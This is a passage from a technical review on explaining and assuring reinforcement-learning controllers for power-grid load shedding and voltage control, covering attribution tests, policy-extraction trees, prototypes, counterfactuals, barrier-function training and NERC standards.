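Researchers are increasingly using language models to generate explanations. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (Nanduri, Hussain and Bui, 2026) proposes automatically writing explanations for energy systems. *Evaluating the effectiveness of LLMs for explainable deep reinforcement learning* (Belouadah, Ruiz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) tests how well language models explain learned agents.

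### A minimum test protocol

The protocol below is a proposal based on these weaknesses, not an established standard. It needs at least 100 decisions, enough to estimate a success rate near 80% to within about 8 percentage points. Before seeing any scores, the analyst should set the pass marks and select decisions that cover every type of action and load level.

1. Record the version of the network, the output explained, the alternative action, the baseline states, the number of coalitions and the random seed, so that someone else can reproduce each score.
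2. Run each attribution 20 times with new samples, and repeat it with a second baseline. Report inputs as tied if their order does not settle.
3. Randomise the weights and recompute the scores. Report their rank correlation with the originals, and the originals' correlation with a simple list of inputs sorted by distance from the baseline.
4. Replace the three highest-scored inputs with their baseline values, then three random ones, then the three lowest. Treat neighbouring buses as groups. For each set, report how often the action changes and how far the agent's preference moves.
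5. Explain the same decisions with a second method. Where the signs differ, vary the input over its operating range and plot the agent's response.
6. Change the loads in the grid model to move high-scored and low-scored voltages by the same amount, and re-solve the power flow. Include the two mixed states, so that the result shows whether the tested voltage or the others changed the action.
7. If a language model writes the explanation, have software check every bus, device and connection it mentions against the grid model. Repeat the writing with scrambled scores, and let operators who know the feeder judge the text.
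8. Train at least five versions of the controller with different random seeds to see which rankings survive retraining. Repeat steps 1 to 7 for each new version before anyone relies on its explanations.

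## Explaining with decision trees, prototypes and counterfactuals

An attribution only divides one output among the inputs at one moment, so it can pass all of these tests and still not answer the user's question. An assessor of a load-shedding controller may want to know the rule it follows in every fault. An operator watching a slow voltage controller may only want to know whether today resembles days it has handled before. After an outage, an analyst may want to know how much milder the fault would have had to be for a district to keep its power. Decision trees, prototypes and counterfactuals address these questions more directly, but there is as little evidence for them on grid controllers as there is for SHAP.

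### Fitting a tree to a load-shedding agent

A decision tree is a flow chart of yes/no tests on the measurements, with an action at the end of each branch. In policy extraction, an engineer fits such a tree to a neural network's recorded decisions. Yuxin Dai and colleagues did this for undervoltage load shedding in *Enhanced Oblique Decision Tree Enabled Policy Extraction for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Several of them had worked with Ke Zhang on the DeepSHAP study of emergency control.

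They trained an agent, recorded pairs of states and actions as it ran, and fitted a tree to the pairs. A patent application from the same group, Wuhan University's *Deep reinforcement learning emergency control strategy extraction method for power system* (2022), describes the set-up in more detail. The agent was a Q-network on the IEEE 39-bus system, its inputs included measurements from several past moments, and the pairs were recorded in specific fault scenarios.

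An ordinary tree tests one measurement at a time, for example whether the voltage at bus 7 is below 0.88 p.u. An oblique tree tests a weighted sum of measurements:

$$w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n > b$$

Oblique trees suit load shedding because the agent's decisions depend on whether a voltage is rising. An oblique tree can subtract an earlier reading from the latest one in a single test. An ordinary tree can only approximate the subtraction with a series of tests, such as "above 0.80 now and below 0.80 before", repeated at 0.82 and so on. This tree is deep, and a small change in the recorded data can rearrange it.

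To choose the weights, Dai's team used the information gain ratio:

$$\text{gain ratio} = \frac{H(D) - \sum_k \frac{|D_k|}{|D|}\,H(D_k)}{-\sum_k \frac{|D_k|}{|D|}\log_2 \frac{|D_k|}{|D|}}$$

Here *D* is the set of recorded decisions that reach a test, *D*<sub>k</sub> is the subset that goes down branch *k*, and *H* is the entropy of the actions in a set, which is zero if they are all the same. The numerator is the information gain, which is how much the test reduces this entropy. The denominator is small for lopsided splits, so the ratio favours tests that cleanly isolate a small group. If 10 of 1,000 decisions are orders to shed load, a test that isolates exactly those 10 has an information gain of only 0.08 bits but a gain ratio of 1, the maximum for two actions.

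Dai and colleagues evaluated the trees on fidelity (how closely a tree's decisions match the network's), control performance (how well the tree does when it controls the simulated grid itself) and complexity (the tree's size). They report that their tree performed better than an ordinary tree, an earlier type of oblique tree and the network. Its advantage over the network must be in control performance or size, because the network matches its own decisions perfectly and no tree could score higher on fidelity. They also call the tree's performance comparable to the network's, which suggests that any gain in control was small.

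A tree's fidelity to a load-shedding agent can be misleadingly high because most of the agent's decisions are to do nothing. Huang and colleagues' agent makes 50 decisions in a five-second event. At each of three buses, it can disconnect 20% of the load at most five times, so at least 35 of the 50 decisions disconnect no load. Ignoring orders to shed load that is already disconnected, a tree that never shed load would match the agent at least 70% of the time. An assessor should therefore ask for the fidelity of each action separately.

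### A description or a new controller

Dai's team suggests two uses for the tree, which need different evidence: explaining the network's decisions to dispatchers, and replacing the network in field devices with little computing power.

If the network stays in control, the tree only describes it. A tree with 95% fidelity would differ from the network on two or three decisions in a five-second event. Software can run both and flag each mismatch, but the two can also choose the same action for different reasons. For example, both may shed load at bus 7, the tree because of the voltage there and the network because of the voltage at bus 8.

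If the tree replaces the network, the path an input takes through the tree is the actual reason for the action. Engineers then have to test the tree as a new controller, because the network's test results do not apply to it. A tree that controls the grid better than the network must act differently in some states, which is an advantage if the tree replaces the network but makes it a less accurate description of the network.

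*Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) finds this conflict in earlier extraction methods, which increase the new policy's reward but neglect its consistency with the original. Its own method adds a fidelity measure to the training signal. In the computer game StarCraft II, this change improved both performance and consistency over the earlier methods. In the Wuhan patent, the user instead compares trees on the three metrics and picks one to suit the purpose. Fidelity matters most when the tree is meant to describe the original policy.

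A tree may be hard to read even when it is the controller. With 110 measurements, each oblique test can have 110 weights, so a tree with five levels of tests could have 31 tests and 3,410 weights. That is far fewer than the network's 96,000, but still too many for an engineer to check by eye. Sparse trees limit each test to a few measurements, and *Sparse Oblique Decision Tree for Power System Security Rules Extraction and Embedding* (2020) uses them to extract rules for whether a grid is operating securely. Attribution can also help, because its scores are easy to calculate exactly for a weighted sum and show which measurements most affected a test's result.

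*Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* applies the same idea to an agent that changes the connections in a 14-bus grid. It compresses the agent into a decision tree and a random forest, and reports that performance stays the same or improves. A random forest combines the outputs of many trees, so its decisions are harder to follow than a single tree's.

### Converting the network exactly

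Logemann and Veith (2024) point out in *Analyzing Exact Output Regions of Reinforcement Learning Policy Neural Networks* that a tree fitted to recorded decisions covers only what the agent has done so far. Dai's tree, for instance, comes from a limited set of fault scenarios. Logemann and Veith avoid this problem by converting the network itself into an equivalent tree.

The conversion works for networks built from units like the one in the DeepSHAP example, which output zero when off and their total input when on. For any fixed pattern of on and off units, each output of the network is a weighted sum of the measurements. Each test in the tree checks whether one unit is on, and each branch ends in the weighted sums that produce the commands. The software removes branches that no input can reach.

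The resulting tree has perfect fidelity, but it can become enormous. The load-shedding agent of Huang and colleagues has 512 hidden units, which gives 2⁵¹² patterns in theory. Most are impossible, but the rest would probably still be far too many to read.

Logemann and Veith tried the conversion on a very simple voltage controller for a standard medium-voltage test grid. The agent receives the voltages at ten buses and sets the active and reactive power of the solar generation at bus 5. The analysis found only two regions, and nearly all simulated states fell into the same one. In that region, the voltage at bus 5 has the largest weight in the reactive-power output, 0.019, followed by buses 2 and 11 at 0.018 each. Logemann and Veith conclude that the agent has learned something about the grid's layout, because it gives the most weight to its own bus and nearly as much to bus 2, which is close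 to the main transformer.

The same weights show that the agent hardly reacts to voltage. According to the paper, the voltages at all the buses follow very similar curves, so positive and negative weights largely cancel. The ten weights for reactive power add up to about 0.030, and those for active power to about 0.003. If every voltage rises by 0.05 p.u., the network's reactive-power output changes by only 0.0015. In the simulation, voltages ranged from about 1.03 to 1.11 p.u., while the reactive-power set point stayed between about 0.735 and 0.743 megavars. Like GridMind, this agent had in effect learned a fixed setting. The full formula makes this obvious, whereas a ranking of the inputs would have put bus 5 first and hidden it.

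### Prototypes from a Slovenian network

A prototype explanation gives a precedent rather than a rule, naming a recorded situation that resembles the present one and the action that goes with it. Dobravec and Žabkar applied this to a simulation of a real low-voltage network in Srakovlje, in north-western Slovenia. The network is operated by Dobravec's employer, Elektro Gorenjska.

The network has 26 consumers. Seven are active, meaning each has 11 kW of solar panels and responds to the agent's commands. Over a year the panels produce more than all the consumers use, so the main problem is high voltage. Every 15 minutes, the agent receives the voltage at each bus and sends each active consumer a command between −1 and 1. Negative commands reduce consumption or increase exports, and positive ones reduce generation. The journal version, *Scenario-Guided Temporal Prototypes in Reinforcement Learning*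 (2026), adds that the simulated days come from two years of measurements and that the voltage limits are 0.95 and 1.05 p.u.

The work builds on scenario-based explainability (SBX), a 2024 method by Dobravec and Žabkar that summarises a policy by a few typical stretches of behaviour. SBX records the agent's actions and the activity of the network's last hidden layer over each stretch, groups similar stretches, and selects the recorded stretch nearest the centre of each group. Using day-long stretches of 96 steps, they found three patterns: low load with voltages near nominal, ordinary variable daytime operation, and strong sun with high voltages, especially at the ends of lines.

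The 2025 study turns these patterns, called temporal prototypes, into a controller. A further network condenses the latest 96 steps into a point *z* and each prototype into a point *e*<sub>k</sub>. The activation of prototype *k* is

$$a_k = \log\frac{\lVert z-e_k\rVert^2+1}{\lVert z-e_k\rVert^2+\varepsilon}$$

where ε is a small positive number. The activation is large when the two points are close and nearly zero when they are far apart. Each command is a weighted sum of the three activations, and training adjusts the controller to imitate the original agent. The explanation is then that the situation resembles, say, the sunny pattern, so the controller reduces generation at certain consumers. If a utility runs this controller, the explanation matches how it calculates its commands. But nobody can easily see why the network places two days close together.

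Dobravec and Žabkar compared the original agent with this controller and with one that uses single states as prototypes, over 20 simulated days:

| Controller | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 221.8 | 12.6 | 201.0–257.5 |
| Single-state prototypes | 220.7 | 17.9 | 185.8–249.5 |
| Temporal prototypes | 211.5 | 14.6 | 168.4–231.8 |

The 1.1-point loss with single-state prototypes could easily be chance. The 10.3-point loss with temporal prototypes is about 2.4 times its standard error if the days are independent, so it is probably real. Dobravec and Žabkar call it modest, at about 5%, but its importance depends on the network's score with no control, which neither version reports. If that score were 200 points, the temporal prototypes would have lost nearly half of the original agent's benefit.

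The three patterns are also poorly separated. The silhouette score compares a stretch's average distance *a* to the others in its own group with its average distance *b* to the nearest other group:

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

A score of 1 means perfectly distinct groups and 0 means they overlap. The average here was 0.099, so a typical stretch is only about 10% closer to its own group than to the nearest other group. Dobravec and Žabkar tried two to eight groups and chose three, although two scored higher (0.131 against 0.118). In the journal version, they justify this choice partly by the groups' stability and distinct voltage and action profiles.

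The patterns can still be useful despite their weak separation, since days can range gradually from dull to sunny. But for many days, naming a single closest pattern would be almost arbitrary, so an operator should see all three activations. Time of day may also make the groups harder to separate, because the journal version pads missing history at the start of a recording. If each recording is one day long, half of the window at noon is padding.

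The error in the commands is harder to interpret. Dobravec and Žabkar report a mean squared error of 3.218 between the temporal-prototype controller and the original agent. For commands between −1 and 1, the largest possible squared error is 4. The figure could mean three very different things:

| What 3.218 may measure | Typical error per command | Share of the full range |
|---|---|---|
| Average for one command | 1.79 | 90% |
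| Sum over seven commands | 0.68 | 34% |
| Sum over seven commands and 96 steps | 0.07 | 3.5% |

On the first reading, a controller that always sent zero would match the agent better, since its squared error could not exceed 1. The high reward makes that reading unlikely. According to the paper, the error was measured at the final step of each stretch, which fits the second reading. The journal version supports the third, because it sums a similar error over the whole stretch in a car-racing test, but it gives no such error for the grid. The reward does not establish which reading is correct, since seven consumers on one small network can partly substitute for each other.

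Both versions call the explanations faithful, but they are faithful to the original agent only on the third reading. The journal version adds the condition that the prototypes must represent frequent behaviour, and warns that rare but dangerous events may need their own prototypes or other safeguards. This is a serious limitation for load shedding, because every event that matters is rare. Experts at Elektro Gorenjska confirmed that the explanations matched their intuition, which is evidence that the explanations are plausible, not that they are faithful.

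Unlike attribution, prototypes can show when a situation resembles nothing in the library, because all the activations are then low. The journal version suggests that a person should approve the action in such cases.

### What would have had to differ

A counterfactual explanation answers the question "what would have had to differ for another action?" For a policy π in state *s*, software looks for the nearest state *s′* in which the policy chooses a different action *a′*:

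$$\min_{s'}\; d(s,s') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \pi(s')=a'$$

A counterfactual explanation might be that the agent would have left the load at bus 7 connected if the voltage there had been 0.89 p.u. instead of 0.86. An attribution score does not give such a threshold. An analyst can also verify the counterfactual by running the network once.

One decision usually has many counterfactuals, and the nearest may not be the most useful. *Restoring Feasibility in Power Grid Optimization* (2025) looks for small changes that make an unsolvable grid-optimisation problem solvable, and generates several such counterfactuals at once. Its formula favours changes that achieve the desired result, stay close to the original input and differ from one another, and also accounts for how many inputs have to change.

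No one seems to have published counterfactual explanations for a learned load-shedding or voltage controller. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, found few counterfactual methods for learned agents of any kind. The ones they describe use generative networks to produce altered states, and one was explicitly designed to make those states realistic.

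Marzari, Leofante and Marchesini (2025), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies for Power Grid Operations*, cite that survey in proposing a research programme for power grids. They plan to design controllers and explanation methods together, and to use counterfactuals to show how changes in an agent's input affect the system's performance. Their results so far concern only training, and the paper does not explain any agent's decisions with a counterfactual. On a grid with six substations, they had agents restart part of their training from states in which they had acted unsafely. Over 50 runs per method, these agents earned more reward and broke line limits less often than standard agents.

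Marzari and colleagues want the counterfactuals to be robust, meaning that they remain valid after small changes to the input or the network. Robustness matters for grid controllers because a small error in an estimated voltage can invalidate a counterfactual that lies at a threshold, and retraining the agent can move the threshold. Accepting only counterfactuals in which the other action scores clearly higher than the original one would help with both problems.

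The alternative state must also be physically possible. The nearest state under the formula might differ only in the latest reading at bus 7, a change no fault would produce. The analyst can avoid this, as when testing an attribution, by changing a cause, such as the length of the fault, in a simulator. For slow voltage control, the analyst can re-solve the power flow instead.

If the agent sheds the load at bus 7 after a fault lasting 0.08 seconds, the analyst could search for the longest fault after which it keeps that load connected. If there is a single threshold, seven simulations, each halving the search interval, would locate it to within a thousandth of a second. On the workstation that Huang and colleagues used, simulating seven five-second events would take less than half a minute. The result is also easy to explain to others, for example that the district would have kept its power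 if the breakers had cleared the fault in 0.05 seconds.

A shorter fault may change the agent's earlier decisions as well. If the agent now sheds load at bus 4 first, that could be why bus 7 stays connected. So the analyst has to report whether the simulation held the earlier actions fixed or let the agent choose again.

Counterfactuals can also keep the state and change the action. *Counterfactual Action-Conditioned Graph Prediction for Cascading-Failure Mitigation in Power Systems* (2026) does this for failures that spread through a grid. It simulates the grid several times from the same state after an initial outage, with a different first action each time: doing nothing, shifting generation or reconnecting a line. No action is taken in later steps, so any difference between the simulations comes from the first action.

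The TenneT operators looked for this kind of information, but it describes the grid's response, not the controller's reasons. It could also mislead in load shedding, where an agent that waits now can still shed load a tenth of a second later. The analyst should therefore also simulate the agent continuing to act after the first step.

None of these forms measures how sure the controller is, but between them they cover most of what operators and assessors ask:

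| Form of explanation | Questions it can answer | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive attribution | Why this action and not another? Why now and not a moment ago? | Scores for both actions and a suitable baseline |
| Tree that describes the network | Roughly what rule does the controller follow? | High fidelity for every action, including rare ones |
| Tree that replaces the network | What exact rule does the controller follow? Why this action? | Tests of the tree as a new controller, and short rules |
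| Prototypes | Which past situation does this resemble? Is it unfamiliar enough for a person to step in? | Distinct patterns that include rare events |
| Counterfactual state | What would have had to differ for another action? | A simulator that rules out impossible states |
| Simulated alternative action | What happens next under each action? | A simulator and an assumption about later actions |

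## Using attributions in a safety case

Before a utility lets a learned controller disconnect customers, someone has to show that the controller is acceptably safe. In many industries the developer does this with a safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines as an organised, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for its intended setting. The argument is about outcomes, such as whether voltage recovers. An attribution describes how the controller arrived at a command, so it can serve only as evidence for a claim about outcomes, and it supports some claims much better than others.

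Take a load-shedding agent like that of Huang and colleagues, which reads eleven quantities and can shed load at three buses every tenth of a second. A short safety case for one version of its network, on one grid, could make four claims:

| Claim | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| It sheds enough | Every monitored voltage meets the recovery criterion in every contingency (fault or outage) that planners consider credible |
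| It does not shed needlessly | It sheds nothing when voltage would recover anyway, and little more than the minimum otherwise |
| It tolerates bad measurements | The first two claims still hold when a measurement is missing, frozen or wrong |
| People can supervise and investigate it | Staff can see its status and switch it off, and can reconstruct any decision afterwards |

### Shedding enough in every credible contingency

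Simulation gives the most direct evidence. Engineers run each contingency at several load levels and record whether voltage meets the criterion, because a safety case needs a pass or fail result for each scenario. Huang and colleagues' 960 test scenarios are a start, but their comparison with relays counts how often the agent earned the higher reward, which it can do even when both fail.

If the agent passes *n* randomly drawn scenarios without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than about 3/*n* of such scenarios. Passing all 462 scenarios that required shedding would give an upper bound of 0.65%. Lowering that bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 scenarios without a failure, which would run in under three hours on the workstation that Huang and colleagues used.

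The bound holds only for scenarios drawn in the same way. *Power System CBFs* (Albustami, Taha and Johnson, 2026) makes this criticism of grid practice in general, arguing that engineers validate controllers almost entirely by simulating a handful of contingencies, and that these simulations cannot certify the operating states and disturbances in between.

Attributions add little to this claim. Even if the scores for an order to shed load at bus 7 are sensible, they do not show that shedding 20% of the load was enough. But the scores can help identify further scenarios to test, such as the line outage that separates buses 7 and 8.

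### What constrained and barrier-function training guarantee

Another approach is to build the limits into training. A PNNL group tried this in two studies on the 39-bus grid, with the same recovery criterion and the same three controlled buses. Both studies used augmented random search, which tries random changes to the network's weights, then moves the weights in the directions that raised the reward.

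In the constrained version, Vu and colleagues defined a function that is positive while voltages are within limits. From 1.5 seconds after the fault clears, it is

$$f = 0.275^2 - \max_i\,(V_i - 1.225)^2$$

which is zero at 0.95 and 1.5 p.u. and positive in between. Training maximises the reward subject to the condition that the average of *f* is at least zero. An average can hide violations. If the lowest voltage is 1.00 p.u., *f* is 0.025, and if it is 0.90 p.u., *f* is −0.030. An agent that left a bus at 0.90 p.u. in five events out of eleven, and held 1.00 p.u. in the other six, would meet the condition exactly.

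The training procedure is stricter than the condition. After each round, it doubles the weight on *f* if any simulated fault broke a limit, and otherwise halves it. This discourages the agent from violating limits in the training faults, but less strongly after each round without a violation.

The other version appears in Vu, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), in *Barrier Function-based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Control of Power Systems*. It subtracts a barrier term from the reward, which grows without limit as a voltage approaches its bound *b*:

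$$B = \sum_i \frac{1}{(V_i - b)^2}$$

The bound *b* rises in steps with the recovery criterion, from 0.7 to 0.95 p.u. Vu and colleagues argue that the reward cannot fall to minus infinity because training raises the expected reward. They conclude that the barrier term stays finite and voltages "almost surely" never violate their bounds.

The last step does not follow, because the printed barrier is infinite only at the bound itself. These are its values for a single bus once the bound has reached 0.95 p.u.:

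| Voltage (p.u.) | Barrier term |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 400 |
| 0.96 | 10,000 |
| 0.95 | Infinite |
| 0.94 | 10,000 |
| 0.85 | 100 |

A bus at 0.85 p.u. incurs a smaller barrier penalty than a healthy bus at 1.00. The argument would still work if every voltage had to pass through the bound on its way to a violation, but a simulation advances in steps, so a voltage can skip past the bound between them. The bound also rises from 0.8 to 0.9 p.u. half a second after the fault clears, which puts a bus at 0.85 in violation without its voltage having touched 0.9. Only the ordinary reward, which the barrier version keeps, penalises voltages for staying low.

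Barrier-function training penalizes agents for coming close to a bound, so it tends to select agents that stay away from it in the training faults. It does not guarantee how they will behave in other faults. It also does not check their actions in operation, where the trained network runs alone.

Both studies trained agents on nine scenarios, with faults at buses 4, 15 and 21 lasting 0, 0.15 or 0.28 seconds. Only six scenarios contain a fault, because a duration of zero means there is none. Both studies show results for the same two 0.15-second faults, one at bus 4, which was in the training set, and one at bus 7, which was not. After the fault at bus 4, an agent with standard training left three buses below 0.9 p.u. at 0.5 seconds and two below 0.95 p.u. at 1.5 seconds, while voltages under both safe agents recovered as required. Both safe agents also did better than the standard agent after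 the fault at bus 7.

The tests on two faults are encouraging evidence that the methods help, but they cannot support a claim about every credible contingency. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Grid Voltage Control* (2021), which presents the two methods together, concludes that the resulting policy could prevent the grid from violating its safety bounds. A safety case would need to limit that conclusion to the faults tested.

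### Run-time filters and formal verification

Albustami and colleagues use barrier functions differently, in a filter that checks each command while the controller is running. For a voltage *v* with limits of 0.95 and 1.05 p.u., the barrier function is

$$h = (v - 0.95)(1.05 - v)$$

which is positive inside the limits and negative outside. In its simplest form, the filter allows a command only if

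$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h$$

where the dot means the rate of change and α is a positive constant. The margin *h* may shrink, but ever more slowly as it approaches zero, so it never becomes negative. At each step the filter finds the command closest to the controller's own that meets the condition. Voltage responds to a command only after several stages of a generator's controls, so the full condition involves up to the fifth derivative of *h*.

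The controller inside the filter can be a neural network because the guarantee does not depend on how the controller computes its commands. The guarantee does depend on an accurate grid model, good estimates of the grid's state, and enough control range. When load on the 39-bus model rose by 15% in one second, the worst barrier value corresponded to a voltage of about 0.84 p.u. without the filter and about 0.92 p.u. with it. The voltage with the filter was still below the limit because the filter could change the generators' voltage set points only by a limited amount. When load rose by 20%, the simulation collapsed after 2.61 seconds without the filter but did not collapse with it.

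Formal verification proves that no disturbance in a defined class can push the grid out of its limits. Albustami and colleagues compute a region that contains every possible path of the grid's state and check that it stays inside the limits. They obtained proofs for two mild disturbances, each a 2% rise in load with small forecast errors. One proof covers voltages on a four-generator grid for 1.5 seconds. The other covers frequency, but not voltage, on the 39-bus grid for 2.5 seconds, and took about eight minutes to compute.

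The computation grows quickly with grid size. Preparing a 140-bus model did not finish in practical time, and real transmission grids have thousands of buses. *A New Neural Network Paradigm for Scalable and Generalizable Stability Analysis* (2025) describes the same problem with a learned stability function and resorts to empirical checks for medium-sized networks.

None of this yet applies to load shedding, because the theory covers smooth behaviour between switching events. Short circuits, breaker openings and the disconnection of a block of load are all switching events. Albustami and colleagues leave protection logic to future work.

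### A conventional relay as fallback

Undervoltage relays can stay in place as a backup to a learned controller. The controller acts first, and each relay waits slightly longer before it sheds load. A relay measures the voltage at its own substation, so it still works if the controller crashes or loses its communications. The developer can then argue for a more modest claim, that customers are at least as well protected as they are today.

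That claim needs its own evidence. In Huang and colleagues' test with a fault at bus 3, the relays shed load but voltage still did not recover. The fallback can fail in the same cases that justify a learned controller. A relay also cannot reconnect load that the controller shed by mistake. If the relay's delay is too short, it and the controller will both shed load for the same dip, and the combined amount could push voltage too high.

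Engineers should simulate the controller and the load-shedding relays together, with the controller working, switched off from the start, and failing halfway through an event. The controller's training may never have included a relay shedding load, so its decisions could change when that happens.

### Shedding no more than necessary

To test the second claim, engineers can run each scenario again without the controller. If voltage recovers anyway, any load the controller shed was unnecessary. Where shedding is needed, they can search for the smallest amount that works and compare it with what the controller shed. The two safe-training studies show voltages for their test faults but not how much load the agents shed, so the agents may have achieved the better recovery by disconnecting more customers. A barrier would tend to increase shedding, because it rewards the agent for keeping voltages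 well away from their bounds.

Verification is more practical here because proving one important property requires only the network's weights, not a grid model. The property is that the agent never sheds load while all its voltage readings are above 0.95 p.u. In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues proved properties of this kind for aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 hidden units. The proof could be much harder for the load-shedding agent, which has 110 inputs where those networks had five, but it would cover every healthy state instead of a sample.

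A fixed cap on the load that the controller may disconnect in one event is even simpler. It limits the damage from needless shedding regardless of what the network computes, although a low cap weakens the first claim.

Attributions are most useful for the claim that the agent does not shed load needlessly, because an agent that does so is often reacting to the wrong input. For example, an agent might use the load still connected at bus 18 to judge how much time has passed. Its attribution scores would show this dependence even if every simulation ended well, and the engineer could then build a scenario in which that load is out for maintenance. The result of that scenario goes into the safety case, with the attribution given as the reason for running it.

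### Missing and corrupted measurements

Engineers can test the third claim by repeating the simulations with faulty inputs. Each of the eleven quantities can be missing, frozen or offset, which gives 33 faults. Testing these one at a time in all 462 scenarios that required shedding would take 15,246 runs, or about 13 hours on Huang and colleagues' workstation. Engineers can therefore test all 33 without ranking the inputs first.

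A ranking becomes useful when failures combine or there are many inputs. Eleven quantities form 55 pairs, but 400 inputs, a typical number for the Zhangjiagang voltage agent, form 79,800. Attributions can rank the pairs so that those most likely to matter are checked first. They should use the marginal version of absence, which shows dependence on a single sensor more clearly.

The ranking does not show that low-scored inputs are harmless, because a broken sensor can report values that no baseline contains. In *Exploring the Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Emergency Control*, Wan, Zeng and Sun (2022) simulated deliberate interference with a load-shedding agent's measurements. The interference raised the share of time the agent left voltage below the recovery standard from 0.7% to between 27% and 39%, and defences reduced that share. Evidence that low-scored inputs are harmless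 has to come from tests with faulty data, plausibility checks on the inputs, and a relay that does not use the same inputs.

### Supervision and investigation

To supervise the controller, operators need its status and a way to switch it off, neither of which involves attribution. Investigators first need records. The agent receives eleven new numbers every tenth of a second, or about 14 gigabytes a year at four bytes each, so a utility has no good reason to discard them. With these numbers and the network's exact weights, an analyst can reproduce every command.

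Feature attribution can support a root-cause argument, in which the developer justifies safety by explaining a past failure and removing its cause. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes how developers compare competing hypotheses about the cause, using methods such as ablations, audits and counterfactuals, then install a remedy and verify it. The paper lists interpretability studies among the evidence for such arguments, alongside incident analyses and checks after the remedy.

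Suppose the agent sheds load at bus 7 while voltage there is already recovering. The cause could be a frozen sensor, a misread load fraction at bus 18, or a type of fault missing from training. If the load fraction at bus 18 receives most of the attribution score, the analyst corrects it and reruns the event. If the agent no longer sheds load, the developers retrain it and rerun both the event and the whole test set. The scores save the analyst time, but the reruns establish the cause and show that the remedy works.

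### The argument for attributions as evidence

Engineers normally assess safety-critical software against a specification written in advance. A learned model often has none, and because the model is opaque, nobody can inspect what it learned instead. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2022) addresses this problem, using as its example a system that advises when to take patients off a ventilator. It concludes that explanations have a valuable role in a safety case but cannot assure safety by themselves.

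Load shedding has a clear specification for voltage but none for which measurements should drive each decision. This matters because an agent can pass every test for a bad reason if all the tests share the same flaw. In both PNNL studies, the fault begins one second into the simulation. The barrier-trained agent's network has a memory that carries over between steps, so it could in principle learn to time its response to the one-second mark. More tests with the same start time would not reveal this, but an attribution that divided the credit between the memory and the present voltages might. The engineer could then vary the start time.

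*Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* trained an agent to run three 30 kW air compressors at a tool factory, using a simulation built from two weeks of plant data. On one representative day of recorded demand, the agent used about 4% less energy than the installed controller and kept pressure below the 8 bar limit. The researchers then examined the agent in three ways.

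In the perturbation tests, the study plotted the agent's commands as forecast demand rose from zero to three times the largest compressor's capacity, with pressure held at fixed values from 7.9 to 8.3 bar. With three compressors, the commands rose in jumps as the agent brought in more machines. The study also averaged gradients over 800 random states and computed SHAP values for 120. Both methods ranked pressure first in every configuration and agreed on most of the remaining order. In one configuration, SHAP ranked a compressor's state above the demand forecast, while the gradients ranked them the other way round.

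The team also computed SHAP values for an agent after only five rounds of training. A compressor's state ranked highest, ahead of pressure. They present this as a warning that attributions mean little for an incompetent agent, but it also shows that attributions can help people detect such an agent.

The perturbation tests are the strongest evidence for a safety case, because they show what the agent does on both sides of the pressure limit. The attributions helped confirm that pressure was the right input to vary. For a load-shedding agent, an engineer could similarly use attributions to choose two or three voltages, then plot the agent's commands over their full range.

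### The argument against

Critics first object that explaining a sample of decisions doesn't limit what the network might do in the rest. Suppose two networks agree everywhere except in a rare state, where one of them disconnects all three buses. If no sampled decision or baseline comes near that state, the two have identical attributions. Simulation also relies on samples, but every run passes or fails, so a perfect record limits the likely failure rate. An attribution doesn't pass or fail unless an engineer sets a criterion in advance, such as requiring local voltages to rank first. If 462 decisions then met that criterion without exception, this would limit how often other inputs rank first, but not how often voltage fails to recover.

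The other objection is that a plausible explanation can make people less careful. Over-reliance on explanations is a known risk, and attribution charts that match an engineer's intuition could make a weak safety case more persuasive without making the controller safer. *Safety cases for frontier AI* reports the same complaint about safety cases in general, that they give a false sense of assurance because an adequate case is very hard to write and review.

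The compressed-air study shows how easily this can happen. Its introduction calls for more work on rare and adversarial situations before anyone fully endorses such agents for safety-critical systems. Later, it presents nine SHAP charts of individual decisions, each for a different combination of pressure and demand, and concludes that this level of interpretability supports deployment in "safety-critical industrial environments". None of the charts shows a sensor fault or a compressor failure.

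Cynthia Rudin takes the objection further in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). She argues that an explanation that matched a network perfectly would be the network itself, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere, and its user cannot tell where. She also says that interpretable models often perform about as well on structured data with meaningful inputs. Grid measurements fit this description, and replacing the network with a short decision tree would let an assessor read the rule itself. The tree would still need to be tested in all the simulations, since a readable rule can be a bad one. Nobody has yet shown that a tree small enough to read can match a load-shedding network on a large grid.

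The critics are right that attributions cannot support any of the first three claims. Their objections are weaker against using attributions to find tests, because a misleading score then wastes some of an engineer's time but does not put a false statement into the safety case. *Explainable AI*, a Royal Society policy briefing, takes a similar position on AI in general, saying that explainability may be only a first step and that some systems also need assurance of particular properties.

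An attribution score that contradicts the physics of the grid gives an assessor reason to stop and investigate. Agreement with the physics is only weak evidence that the agent is safe, since many unsafe agents would produce the same score.

### What the rules require

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory standards for the high-voltage grid. Its standard for underfrequency load shedding, PRC-006, requires planners to show by dynamic simulation, at least every five years, that their scheme can handle a generation shortfall of up to 25% of the load. The undervoltage standard, PRC-010, requires studies showing that a scheme solves the voltage problem it was built for and works properly with other protection systems. Both standards require an assessment after events in which the scheme operated or should have operated.

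A learned controller may not fall under PRC-010, because NERC's definition of an undervoltage load-shedding program covers distributed relays and excludes centrally controlled shedding. An agent that reads voltages at four buses and sheds load at three is centrally controlled, so it would probably count as a remedial action scheme, an automatic system that takes corrective action when it detects predetermined grid conditions. The word "predetermined" fits awkwardly with an agent meant to handle unforeseen conditions.

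The standard for these schemes, PRC-012, comes close to the four claims:

| Claim | Related requirement in PRC-012 |
|---|---|
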